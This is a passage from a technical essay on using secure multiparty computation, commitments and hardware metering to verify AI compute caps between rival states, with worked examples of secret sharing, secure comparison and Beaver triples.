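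Cryptographers can replace a limit on the number of colluding operators with a list of the coalitions that the parties fear, called an adversary structure. *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, by Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer, shows which lists allow perfectly secure computation. Against semi-honest operators, it is possible if and only if no two coalitions on the list together include every operator. Against malicious operators, it is possible if and only if no three do. If the list contains every coalition up to a given size, these conditions become the familiar limits of fewer than half and fewer than a third of the operators colluding.

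In the example, the list would be {A, C, D}, {B} and {E}. No two of these sets together include all five operators, so B can be safe from semi-honest operators even though three of the five may collude.

A secret can be shared under this list by splitting it into one piece per coalition and withholding each piece from that coalition. The secret 7 can again be the sum of 9, 3 and 8 modulo 13. Only B and E receive the 9, so A, C and D still lack it if they pool their pieces. Everyone except B receives the 3, and everyone except E receives the 8. The Danish auction distributed its decryption keys in the same pattern, with three keys and each server missing one.

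Hirt describes a way to compute under such a list. The designer starts with a three-player protocol that survives one cheat, and divides the feared coalitions into three groups. Imaginary players, each simulated jointly by the real operators, replace the three players. Each imaginary player has to withstand only the coalitions in a different two of the groups, so any one coalition can corrupt at most one imaginary player, and the other two behave honestly. The designer builds each imaginary player by the same method from its shorter list. Once a list is down to two coalitions, at least one real operator belongs to neither and can play the part alone.

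For the five operators above, the method quickly produces a three-player protocol between A, B and E, in which C and D have no role. One player must withstand collusion between B and E, and A can be that player. Another must withstand A's bloc colluding with E, so it has to be B. The third has to be E. A's allies therefore add no protection for B, however many of them join.

The arrangement is fragile because it depends on the neutrality of a single state, E. If E might side with B, then {A, C, D} and {B, E} cover all five operators, and perfect security is impossible even against semi-honest operators. Against malicious operators, the original list also fails because its three coalitions together cover all five operators. The treaty would need another independent state, F, to meet the condition.

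The parties can tolerate more collusion if they accept that the protocol may abort. *Best of Both Worlds*, by Acharya, Hazay and colleagues, takes up a problem David Chaum posed in 1989, in which several countries' spymasters want to compute jointly which of their agents are double agents. The spymasters fear both that a majority of the countries will collude and that a minority will break the encryption. The paper proves that one protocol can protect against both. If no two coalitions on the list together include all the operators, the protocol can resist those coalitions even when they are malicious and have unlimited computing power. Against any larger coalition, it still protects the secrets as long as the underlying mathematical problem is hard. The paper calls this fall-back security.

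In the example, B would have unconditional protection against A's bloc. If E joined the bloc, the safety of B's secrets would depend on the mathematical problem being hard to solve, whereas an ordinary honest-majority protocol would no longer protect them. This suits a treaty well, because a list of feared coalitions is a political guess and may be wrong.

Protecting against a list of possible coalitions takes more work than protecting against any coalition up to a set size. Hirt and Maurer showed that for some lists the length of any protocol grows exponentially with the number of operators. If the list leaves out coalitions that are part of larger ones, it has at most ten entries for five operators and 6,435 for fifteen.

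The diplomatic problem may be worse. The list determines the protocol, so all the parties have to see it, and C and D would see that B had listed them as A's clients. The parties might prefer to choose one state from each bloc as operators and use a plain head count, which in the example gives the same protocol without recording anyone's suspicions.

### When several operators fail together

Operators who would never agree to collude can still be compromised by the same attacker, for instance through a shared administrator. From 2011, Estonia's association of IT companies used MPC to collect financial figures from its members, on three servers hosted by three member companies. Because the association was short of resources, one person administered all three servers, and Talviste points out that this person could potentially have reconstructed the original figures. The association used the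 system twice, then decided it did not need so much privacy and switched to a more open method.

A small risk shared by all the operators can outweigh the risk calculated by treating them as independent. Suppose each of five operators has a 10% chance of being compromised independently, and there is also a 2% chance that a single event compromises all five. If three operators can rebuild the secrets, the shared risk raises the chance of a leak from 0.86% to 2.8%. If it takes all five, the chance rises from 0.001% to 2%. Requiring all five then adds little protection, and money would be better spent on finding out what the operators have in common.

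Software is the most likely weakness for the servers to have in common. Cybernetica made the MPC platform for the Estonian association and hosted one of the servers, so the other two companies ran a program written by a fellow operator. The Danish auction had the same arrangement with SIMAP. This was harmless among organisations that trusted the developers, but between rivals, one hidden flaw in a program they all run could expose every share at once. A treaty would do better to publish a specification and have each state write its own program from it. The programs would still have to exchange compatible messages, and testing them against one another would take time, but an attacker would need a separate flaw for each.

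Chips raise the same problem. If all five operators buy processors from one vendor, the vendor, or a government that can compel it, could act as a coalition of all five. Inspection may not catch this. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which left the circuit layout unchanged and was nearly impossible to detect with an electron microscope. For the three computers that evaluate evidence in his scheme, he recommends independent supply chains and as little shared code and design as possible, and the same advice applies to operators. It is hard to follow because few countries make advanced processors, but adding up a few thousand shares does not need one, so a state could use old chips of its own.

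Such precautions are least effective against an intelligence service, which could recruit one technician at each of three operators regardless of relations between their governments. The parties can make this harder by having each operator require two people from different agencies for access to its machine.

Even a careful project can pick operators that an outsider would count as one. In 2015 Estonia used MPC to study whether IT students were failing to graduate on time because they had jobs. The analysts linked about 16 million tax records with 200,000 education records, using three computers that sat on their owners' premises and communicated over the public internet. The owners were Cybernetica and two arms of the Estonian state, the finance ministry's IT centre and the Information System Authority. That was defensible for a domestic study, where the state already held both sets of records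 and the worry was mainly about combining them, but a treaty partner would treat the two state bodies as a single operator.

### Collusion after the verdict

Unless operators delete their shares, they can also collude years later. By then, a government that was neutral when it joined may have new leadership and a new ally. An attacker could also break into three operators months apart, as long as the shares stay the same between break-ins.

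The operators can deal with the patient attacker by refreshing the shares, which changes every share but not the secret. In the earlier Shamir example, the secret was 7 and the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 gave the shares 11, 2 and 6. To refresh them, each operator picks a random line with height 0 at position 0 and sends each of the others that line's height at their position. Suppose the three operators pick slopes of 2, 9 and 7. These add up to 18, or 5 modulo 13, so together they add 5, 10 and 2 to the three shares, which become 3, 12 and 8. The new line still has height 7 at position 0. An attacker who stole the old share 11 from one operator and the new share 12 from another would draw a line through them and get 10 instead of 7.

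Renewing shares periodically is an established technique. Talviste mentions that Dyadic, a company that guards cryptographic keys by splitting them between machines, did this so that an attacker had only a short time to break into all the machines. The operators of a treaty system could renew their shares every night, and could redistribute them at the same time if a member had left or an alliance had shifted.

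Refreshing only works if the operators destroy the old shares, and nobody can prove that they have. Three governments that each kept a copy from the same night can rebuild the secrets at any time. The parties can reduce the loss by choosing what to share. One quarter's computing total may be worth little to a rival in ten years, but a model's weights or an inspector's test for weapons knowledge might still be worth stealing.

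A similar worry is that an eavesdropper can record the messages and decrypt them later with a better computer. Protocols that stay secure when all but one operator collude are exposed to this. Honest-majority protocols avoid it in theory because they assume private channels, but a private channel across an ocean is usually an encrypted one, and the eavesdropper can record that traffic too. States could send one another random keys by diplomatic courier and use each key only once, so that no later computer could decrypt the messages. This would be a modest burden for a few thousand numbers a quarter.

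### Whether a state would send shares abroad

All of this assumes that a state would let shares of its secrets leave the country. Cankaya holds that confidential data must not leave the monitored facility even in encrypted form, and his scheme sends out only hashes and minimal results. If governments adopt that rule literally, they cannot use foreign operators on foreign soil.

A cryptographer could argue that a share is safer than an encrypted file. Someone who steals the file needs only the key, which he may one day find or compute, whereas a single stolen share stays useless however good computers become. A security official might reply that his own experts have examined the mathematics protecting the file, while the share is safe only if foreign governments don't collude. Many defence ministries would probably side with the official.

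The declaring state can protect itself by running one of the computers and insisting on a protocol that needs every operator to take part. But it could then stop any verdict it expected to dislike, so the treaty would have to penalize stopping.

Alternatively, the foreign operators could put their machines inside the declaring state's data centre. Cankaya's scheme has a room of this kind, perhaps as small as three server racks, with one cluster that the declaring state trusts, one that the checking state trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster receives the same evidence in readable form, and nothing leaves the room until their answers agree. With MPC, each machine in the room would hold only shares, so a leak from one foreign machine would do no harm. The machines would also sit on one local network, as the Danish laptops did, so they would exchange messages much faster than machines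 on different continents.

The drawback is that everybody now depends on physical security. The host gains nothing by reading shares of its own secrets, which it already knows. But if it could secretly reprogram all the machines in the room, the effect would be the same as every operator colluding, which no collusion threshold covers. It could then write its own verdict and read any secret test that a rival had entered. The foreign operators would need seals, cameras and probably their own people on site around the clock.

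The host has the opposite fear, that information will leak, because it is letting rivals install computers close to its most valuable data. Cankaya's precautions include power-line filters, radio jamming, one-way optical links and inspection teams of mixed backgrounds who watch each other. He lists installing each side's machines securely, powering them and feeding data in as unsolved problems. He also warns that information could escape from every additional room, which counts against having a separate room in each data centre.

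On-site machines also cannot help with the rules that need MPC most. When a cap covers training in three countries, the figures *a*, *b* and *c* start out in three places, and something derived from them has to cross a border before anyone can add them. If the machines stay in three national data centres, the messages between them break Cankaya's rule, read strictly, even though each message looks random. If the states bring their figures to one room in a neutral country, as Harack and colleagues propose for larger checks, the figures have to travel. Each state could, however, carry its own figure in a locked machine and release only shares inside the room.

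## Tying the secret inputs to what the chips did

Operators can run a protocol correctly in a secure room and still reach a false verdict, because they compute on whatever numbers the states enter. In the earlier training-cap example, three countries' entries totaled 96,985 units against a limit of 100,000. If one country had left out 10,000 units, the true total would be 106,985, which breaches the cap, but the operators would still announce a 1. No message in the protocol would look wrong, and the secrecy that protects honest states would also hide the omission.

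Cryptographers treat the truthfulness of inputs as a separate problem from secure computation. In *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021) note that nothing prevents one of Yao's millionaires from lying about his wealth. Blanton and Jeong (2018), in *Improved Signature Schemes for Secure Multi-Party Computation with Certified Inputs*, point out that the standard definitions of security don't cover truthful inputs, even for protocols that withstand malicious parties. A protocol meets those definitions if it is as secure as giving the inputs to a trusted referee, and a party could give a referee false inputs.

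One remedy is to accept only certified inputs. *Enforcing Input Correctness via Certification in Garbled Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani, 2017) describes a scheme in which an authority certifies a user's data before the user enters them in a joint computation. This suits cases where the authority already knows the facts, as a hospital knows its patients' test results. Between rival states, an inspector who read the figures to certify them would become the trusted referee that the computation is meant to replace. Assurance that the inputs are correct has to come from equipment and records at the data centre, and from a way to trace a number from the chips to the secret shares without anyone reading it.

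### From chip to share

Equipment at the data centre records something about what the chips are doing, and the state immediately publishes a commitment to that record. When a verdict is due, the state makes shares from the same record, and the operators check that the shares match the commitment.

Recording is the weakest part today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own FLOP, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's low-level software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more years to spread widely enough.

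The date of the commitment matters as much as its content. A state that can wait until December to commit will already know whether it has broken the cap, and can write its logs to show compliance. If it has to publish a hash of its logs every day, it can still lie, but it must decide to do so before it knows whether it needs to, and every false entry has to agree with later entries, electricity use and what inspectors see.

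A state could also commit to one file and secret-share another. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) addresses this for preapproved model weights. The program that loads the weights has to hash exactly the bytes it turns into shares, rather than rely on a hash declared by the machine's owner.

### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a recording method that doesn't depend on the chips. A "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and hash the content of all the traffic, in groups of packets. The checking state receives only the hashes, while the declaring state keeps the traffic. The checking state then picks hashes at random, and the declaring state has to bring the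 matching data to a guarded facility, where replaying the declared work shows whether it produced that data. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

Neither side would trust a device that the other had built, so Cankaya and colleagues let each side watch the other's components through passive optical splitters, which are pieces of glass that copy the light in a cable into a second fibre. This avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. The hash algorithm is public, so the declaring state can recompute each hash from its own copy of the traffic and see that only hashes are going to the checking state.

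Packets also have fields that the sender can fill in freely, where a state could hide messages. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a random number, both open their commitments, and the device combines the numbers by exclusive-or, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each must fix its number before seeing the other's. The device also sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

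The hashes could reveal the messages, just as any commitment to a guessable secret can reveal the secret. Chatbots often send their output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a rival could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. They estimate that, in the worst case, the declaring state would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year for a site with 100,000 chips, on disks costing some €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

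The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the device, so somebody has to monitor the site physically, which the paper leaves to others. A state could also hide data in the traffic that passes through the device, because AI models don't always give exactly the same output when they repeat a calculation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect this rate to fall as engineers make model outputs exactly repeatable.

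Nobody appears to have built the device. Cankaya and colleagues call the proposal "conceptual for now" and think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. However, commercial equipment already performs the individual steps at such speeds.

### From traffic to a figure

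Even a perfect record of the traffic would not give the FLOP total needed to check a training cap, because a training run can occupy a building for months and send almost nothing out until it ends. Cankaya and colleagues say that other checks, such as taps on the network between chips, would have to cover how the chips spend their time. The state could then account for its chips' time with verified work, leaving little room for anything secret.

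Very little chip time can be left unexplained. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100. If 10% of their time in a 90-day quarter is unexplained, that is 2.16 million chip-hours, in which the chips could perform up to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over three-quarters of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. A treaty could count all unexplained time as training, which would give the state a strong reason to keep complete records.

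The operators would need the result as a short list, perhaps a few thousand figures for each site and quarter. They could not derive these figures from the traffic themselves, because just confirming that the data were genuine would mean hashing 1,260 petabytes inside a joint computation. That would take about 3.6 × 10²⁰ AND operations, which are slow to compute on secret shares. The declaring state knows its own records, so it could prove in zero knowledge that the figures follow from them, but the volume of data would make that proof enormous too. It would be simpler to have the meters commit to each figure as they record it, so that the joint computation only has to handle the short list.

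### Checking the match without seeing the figures

The obvious way to check a hash is to recompute it on the shares and compare the result with the published one. *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, a public collection of ready-made circuits, includes one for SHA-256, a standard hash function, that takes 22,573 AND operations for each 512-bit block. A list of 4,000 figures of 64 bits each fills 500 blocks, so hashing it takes 11.3 million ANDs. Adding the same figures with the collection's 64-bit adder takes about 252,000, so the check needs about 45 times as many ANDs as the sum.

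Delay can be a bigger problem. In many protocols the operators exchange a round of messages for each layer of ANDs that depends on earlier ones. SHA-256 has 1,607 such layers per block, and each block has to wait for the one before. With 0.1 seconds per round, 500 blocks would take over 22 hours. SHA-3, a newer standard, would hash the same data with 9.1 million ANDs in 5,664 layers, which would take about nine minutes. Treaty parties that plan to check hashes this way should choose SHA-3 at the start, since they cannot change the hashes of past records.

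Checking a signature on shares would take far more computation. The collection has no circuit for this, but its parts allow a rough estimate. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers takes about 130,000 ANDs if the designer builds the circuit from 64-bit multipliers, and checking a standard elliptic-curve signature takes a few thousand such multiplications, or hundreds of millions of ANDs. The operators can avoid this if a meter signs the commitment instead of the figures. The commitment is public, so they can check the signature in the open. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement in Arc, a system for auditing machine learning on private data.

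Agrawal and colleagues found a check that needs less computation, for cases where it is enough to catch cheating some of the time. The committing party publishes several hashes of its data, and the checker has the joint computation recompute one that the party could not predict. This takes less than one AND per bit for inputs of moderate size, but a false entry goes undetected slightly more than half the time. A state that cheated every quarter would have about a 7% chance of getting through a year undetected. However, a single undetected false entry is enough to produce a false verdict, and many governments would find the odds of that too high.

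Arc's own method uses no ANDs. The state treats its figures as the coefficients of a polynomial and publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes the whole polynomial and later lets the state prove the polynomial's value at any point. Suppose the figures are 5, 2 and 8 and arithmetic is modulo 13. The polynomial is then 5z + 2z² + 8z³. When the verdict is due, the state enters its figures as shares. The operators pick a random point, say 3, only after the shares are entered. Each operator evaluates the polynomial on its own shares, which needs only addition and multiplication by public numbers. Their combined result is 249, which is 2 modulo 13. The state has to prove that the polynomial it committed to also equals 2 at that point. If it had entered 4 instead of 8, the operators would have got 11, and the proof would have failed.

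The value 2 would reveal something about the figures, so the state also commits to a random mask, say 6, and then enters it. The operators see only the sum, 8. With a modulus of 13, a false list could match the true one at up to three of the thirteen points. Real systems use moduli more than 70 digits long, which makes a chance match practically impossible.

| Method | ANDs per bit | ANDs for 4,000 figures | Chance of catching a false entry |
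|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 44 | 11.3 million | near certain |
| SHA-3 | 35 | 9.1 million | near certain |
| LowMC, a newer hash designed for MPC | 14 | 3.6 million | near certain, if the hash is sound |
| Random choice of hash (Agrawal and colleagues) | under 1 | under 260,000 | just under half |
| Polynomial commitment (Lycklama and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | near certain |

Lycklama and colleagues report that their check was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested. The operators may still have to convert the shares to a different modulus for the main calculation, which does require them to exchange messages. The fastest version's public parameters come from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could open a commitment to false figures. This risk matters more between governments than between companies. The states could generate the parameters jointly, so that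 nobody can recover the secret as long as one of them destroys its part. Other polynomial commitments have no such secret but take longer to check.

These checks assume that the operators hold valid shares. *MPC-EVM* (2025) describes verifiable secret sharing, in which the state publishes a commitment to every share and anyone can combine the commitments in the same way as the shares. In the earlier Shamir example, the shares were 11, 2 and 6 and the secret was 7. Twice the first share minus the second gives 20, which wraps round to 7. The same calculation on the commitments produces a commitment to the secret, which the operators can compare with the one the state published months before. An operator whose share doesn't match its commitment has to open the commitment or face exclusion.

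Excluding an operator works only if enough honest operators remain. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) describes a protocol for cases where most operators may cheat. Each operator broadcasts commitments to its shares, and the joint computation checks all the commitments before it uses any input.

### The nuclear escrow

A state may have to declare everything at the start of a treaty but be unable to show it yet. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) presents a design for the talks between the United States and North Korea. Washington wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, which Pyongyang feared would become a list of targets if the talks collapsed.

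North Korea would divide its map into 151,200 squares, each roughly a mile across. For every square, it would write down what is there, or that nothing is, and commit to the entry. It would then hash the commitments in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remained. This structure is a Merkle tree. North Korea would publish only the last hash, called the root, which fits on a slip of paper.

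To reveal one square, North Korea opens that square's entry and supplies 18 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. The inspectors recompute the root and compare it with the published one, and they learn nothing about any other square. An entry can also have an outer layer that gives the type of site and an inner layer that gives the number of warheads and the amount of plutonium. North Korea might open the inner layer just before a visit. Each entry includes a random number from the inspecting side, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after the process began.

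Like any commitment, the tree cannot show that the declaration is true, so inspectors have to visit sites. They compare what they see with the entry and can tag the items they count. Each accurate entry makes the unopened ones more believable, especially if the inspectors choose the sites at random. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the square and North Korea opens that entry. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can visit later. If it is empty, they make a special inspection straight away. A state that leaves out a site risks exposure if its rival names the right square, so it has a reason to declare everything at the start.

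A treaty would need a query budget here too, because a rival that could name any number of squares could ask for all 151,200 and map every site.

The same tree could hold an AI treaty's data centres, with each entry listing a site's chips and its committed figures. Operators could then use MPC to add up the figures in entries that stay closed, while inspectors open a few others and visit those sites.

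*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) turns the escrow into a running record. Each warhead has a chain of commitments, and every movement adds a link with a zero-knowledge proof that the treaty allows it. The system uses an American and a Russian hash function together, so the commitments stay binding if either one is sound. An AI treaty might similarly combine an American hash with China's SM3, though checking two hashes on shares would take more work than checking one. Perry and Zhukov's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

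The data come from each country's own warhead database. Perry and Zhukov think these databases are accurate, because a state with false records could lose track of its weapons and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. Cloud companies also keep careful records of chip use, for billing. The argument is weaker for chips, because losing track of one costs its owner some money but is much less dangerous than losing track of a warhead.

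### Chips that nobody declared

Everything so far covers only the sites a state has declared. If the state runs a second data centre in secret, the first one's commitments can be truthful and the verdict still wrong. Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared computing outside the scope of their design, and no check on shares can find it, because the undeclared chips never produced an input.

Nuclear inspectors learned this from experience. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspections in states without nuclear weapons originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then strengthened the system. Inspectors now use tips from intelligence agencies and, in many countries, can investigate suspicious sites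 much more easily. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of the system, but only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations, so the evidence is limited.

For chips, the best starting point is the supply chain and the inventory check described earlier. Remote sensing can help find the sites. Ansari notes that a large data centre shows up in infrared images and in electricity use, but inspectors cannot tell AI training from climate modelling from power readings alone, and no published study gives a false alarm rate. A heat signature is therefore a good reason to inspect a building but weak evidence of a breach. Ansari also warns that supply controls depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, which may not last.

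The inventory check also limits how low the cap can be. If a state hid the 200 missing chips allowed in the earlier example and ran them all year at full power, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming H100 speed. About 320 such chips would reach a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Real training runs get less out of each chip, but negotiators who want a lower cap will still have to accept a smaller allowance for lost chips.

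## Running the protocol: a worked check on total compute

Suppose three states are training a model together, and a treaty caps the project at 100 units of compute, with one unit equal to 10²⁴ FLOP. State A has used 41 units, state B 27 and state C 25. Each state runs one operator, and each figure has already passed the checks that tie it to the meters. The operators must now check whether the total is at most 100 without any state learning another's figure.

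### Adding the figures

All the arithmetic is modulo 1009. Each state splits its figure into three shares and sends one to each operator.

| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Sum | Sum modulo 1009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 312 | 500 | 238 | 1,050 | 41 |
| B's figure | 700 | 150 | 186 | 1,036 | 27 |
| C's figure | 190 | 820 | 24 | 1,034 | 25 |
| Column total, modulo 1009 | 193 | 461 | 448 | 1,102 | 93 |

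Each operator adds up its own column without sending any messages. If the operators then publish their sums, 193, 461 and 448, anyone can add them modulo 1009 and get 93, so the project is within the cap.

Publishing 93 reveals more than is needed to check the rule, though. State A could subtract its own 41 and learn that B and C together used 52 units. From a yes-or-no verdict, it would learn only that they used at most 59. Everyone would also learn that the project has 7 units left, which a rival could use to guess when the next training run will end.

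### Opening only a yes or no

The operators could add without communicating, but they must communicate to compare, because an operator that holds the share 193 cannot tell whether the total is 93 or 900. *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes comparison as one of the main bottlenecks in practical systems, because the operators usually have to work on the binary digits of a number that they hold only as shares.

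Nishide and Ohta's *Multiparty Computation for Interval, Equality, and Comparison without Bit-Decomposition Protocol* presents a way to avoid splitting the secret itself into digits. Before the verdict, the operators jointly generate a random number *r* between 0 and 1,008 that none of them knows, with each of its ten binary digits shared separately. Suppose *r* is 600. Each operator adds its share of *r* to its share of the total, and they open the sum, which is 693. This reveals nothing about the total, because *r* was equally likely to be any of the 1,009 numbers, and so was the sum.

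The total is 693 − *r*, so it lies between 0 and 100 exactly when *r* lies between 593 and 693. The operators hold the digits of *r*, which is secret, and compare it with two public numbers. They test whether *r* is below 694 and whether it is below 593, then subtract the second answer from the first.

The larger of two binary numbers is the one with a 1 at the leftmost digit where they differ. The test against 694 uses this rule. The operators hold every row except the second as shares.

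| Place value | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 600 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 694 (public) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digits differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A difference here or further left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leftmost difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

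The leftmost column where *r* and 694 differ is the 128 column, where 694 has a 1, so *r* is below 694 and the first answer is 1. The leftmost column where *r* and 593 differ is the 8 column, where 593 has a 0, so *r* is not below 593 and the second answer is 0. The operators subtract their shares of the two answers and open the result, 1 − 0 = 1. This means the project has kept to the cap, and nobody has seen its total of 93.

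The operators need to exchange messages only for the fourth row. Each digit in it is 1 if the digit to its left or the digit above it is 1. For two digits *x* and *y*, "*x* or *y*" equals *x* + *y* − *xy*, so the operators have to multiply two secrets. Each comparison takes nine such multiplications, one after another. The other rows need only additions and multiplications by public numbers.

The masked total can wrap round. If *r* were 950, the sum would be 93 + 950 = 1,043, and the operators would open 34, the remainder modulo 1,009. The total would then be within the cap if *r* were at most 34 or at least 943. The opened number is public, so the operators know whether to test *r* against one range or two.

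The same test checks that each state's entry is in range. With three states, the maximum entry can be 336, because three times 336 is 1,008, just below the modulus. The operators run one test per state and can safely open the results, because an honest state always passes. A state that entered 1,000 to act as −9 would fail publicly. Including the three range checks, the verdict takes four tests and 72 multiplications, plus the work of generating four random numbers.

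To make a random binary digit that nobody knows, the operators start with shares of a random secret number. Suppose they work modulo 13 and the secret is 5. They multiply it by itself and reveal the square, 25, which is 12 modulo 13. Since 8 has the same square, nobody can tell whether the secret is 5 or 8. The operators all divide their shares by the smaller root, 5. The hidden result is 1 if the secret was 5, and −1 if it was 8. Adding 1 and halving turns this into a 1 or a 0. Ten such digits give a number from 0 to 1,023, and in the rare case that it is above 1,008, the operators discard it and start again.

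Nishide and Ohta's version of the digit test takes seven rounds of multiplication however long the numbers are, including two rounds to prepare random values. For ten-digit numbers this saves only two rounds over the simple chain, which takes nine, and it uses 170 multiplications instead of nine. For 64-digit numbers the chain would take 63 rounds, so the seven-round test becomes worthwhile if the operators are far apart.

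### Multiplying two secrets

Suppose the operators hold shares of 6 and 7 and want shares of 42. If each one multiplied its share of 6 by its share of 7, the results would not add up to 42, because the full product also includes each operator's share of 6 times every other operator's share of 7.

Beaver (1992), in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*, solved this with material prepared beforehand. The operators start with shares of a triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product. Here the triple is 5, 3 and 15, and nobody knows these numbers. The operators subtract the 5 from the 6 and the 3 from the 7, all on shares, and open the two differences, 1 and 4. Since 6 = 5 + 1 and 7 = 3 + 4,

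6 × 7 = (5 + 1) × (3 + 4) = 15 + 1×3 + 4×5 + 1×4 = 42.

The operators hold shares of 15, 3 and 5, and the 1 and the 4 are public, so each operator can compute its share of the result on its own. One operator also adds the public product 1×4 to its share.

| Modulo 1009 | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first input | 101 | 300 | 614 | 6 |
| Share of the second input | 820 | 90 | 106 | 7 |
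| Shares of the triple | 400, 250, 900 | 600, 700, 100 | 14, 62, 24 | 5, 3, 15 |
| Share of the first difference | 710 | 709 | 600 | 1 (opened) |
| Share of the second difference | 570 | 399 | 44 | 4 (opened) |
| Share of the product | 736 | 173 | 142 | 42 |

Operator 1, for example, computes 900 + 1×250 + 4×400 + 4 = 2,754, which is 736 modulo 1009.

The opened 1 reveals nothing about the 6, because the random number subtracted from the 6 could have been anything. Beaver called a list of prepared triples a "one-time table", by analogy with the one-time pad, a random key that hides a message perfectly if the sender uses it only once. A triple is also safe to use only once. If the operators reused this one to multiply 9 by another number, they would open 9 − 5 = 4, and anyone who remembered the earlier 1 would know that the second secret was 3 larger than the first.

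Beaver wanted to save rounds of messages. Earlier protocols multiplied Shamir shares directly, which takes several steps. Suppose the 6 is the height at position 0 of a line with slope 2, and the 7 is the height at position 0 of a line with slope 3. The shares at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 10 and 12 for the first secret and 10, 13 and 16 for the second. Each operator multiplies its two shares, giving 80, 130 and 192. These points lie on a parabola, and three points are enough to recover its height at 0, which is 3×80 − 3×130 + 192 = 42. If the operators then multiplied two such products together, they would need five points to recover the result, and they have only three.

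So each operator secret-shares its product with a fresh random line, and they all combine the new shares with the same weights, 3, −3 and 1. If the fresh lines have slopes 1, 5 and 4, the operators end up with 34, 26 and 18, which lie on a line with height 42 at position 0. Protecting this step against cheating took more messages. With triples, Beaver needed only one round of openings per layer of multiplications and could do all the harder work beforehand.

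### Where the triples come from

A triple doesn't depend on the states' figures or on the rule, so the operators only need to know roughly how many multiplications a verdict will take. They can make triples at any time in the quarter, and if something goes wrong they can throw them away and start again, because no state has entered anything yet. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues) reports about 13 milliseconds to prepare a multiplication and 0.05 milliseconds to carry it out, so almost all the work can happen before the verdict is due.

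In the simplest arrangement, a dealer makes the triples and sends each operator its shares. Wang and colleagues use a dealer that follows the rules, takes no part in the computation and colludes with nobody. A neutral state could play this role and send the shares by diplomatic courier. But the dealer would know that the first number in the triple was 5, so if any operator told it that the opened difference was 1, it could calculate that the secret was 6. Together, the dealer and one operator could read every figure used in a multiplication, however high the collusion threshold among the operators.

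Rival governments would probably want to make their own triples, and they would need so few that a dealer would save them little work. Sun and Makri's *SoK* surveys 41 protocols for preparing such material, most of which rely on oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption.

In an oblivious transfer, the sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one of them. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Suppose one operator holds 5 and another holds 3, and they want two shares that add up to the product, 15. The 3 is 11 in binary. For the right-hand digit, the first operator picks a random number, say 8, and offers 8 and 8 + 5 = 13. For the other digit, it picks 20 and offers 20 and 20 + 10 = 30. The second operator takes the larger message whenever its digit is 1, so it collects 13 + 30 = 43. The first operator keeps −28, and 43 − 28 = 15. To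 make a full triple, every pair of operators does this for the products that mix their shares. The method is fast but sends a lot of data.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, requires less communication but more computation. In SPDZ, a protocol by Damgård and colleagues, each operator encrypts its random shares under a common key and sends them to the others. The operators add and multiply the encrypted numbers, then jointly decrypt the results so that each ends up with only a share of the product. Each triple takes only one multiplication of encrypted numbers, which keeps the encryption fairly practical. One ciphertext can carry about 12,000 values.

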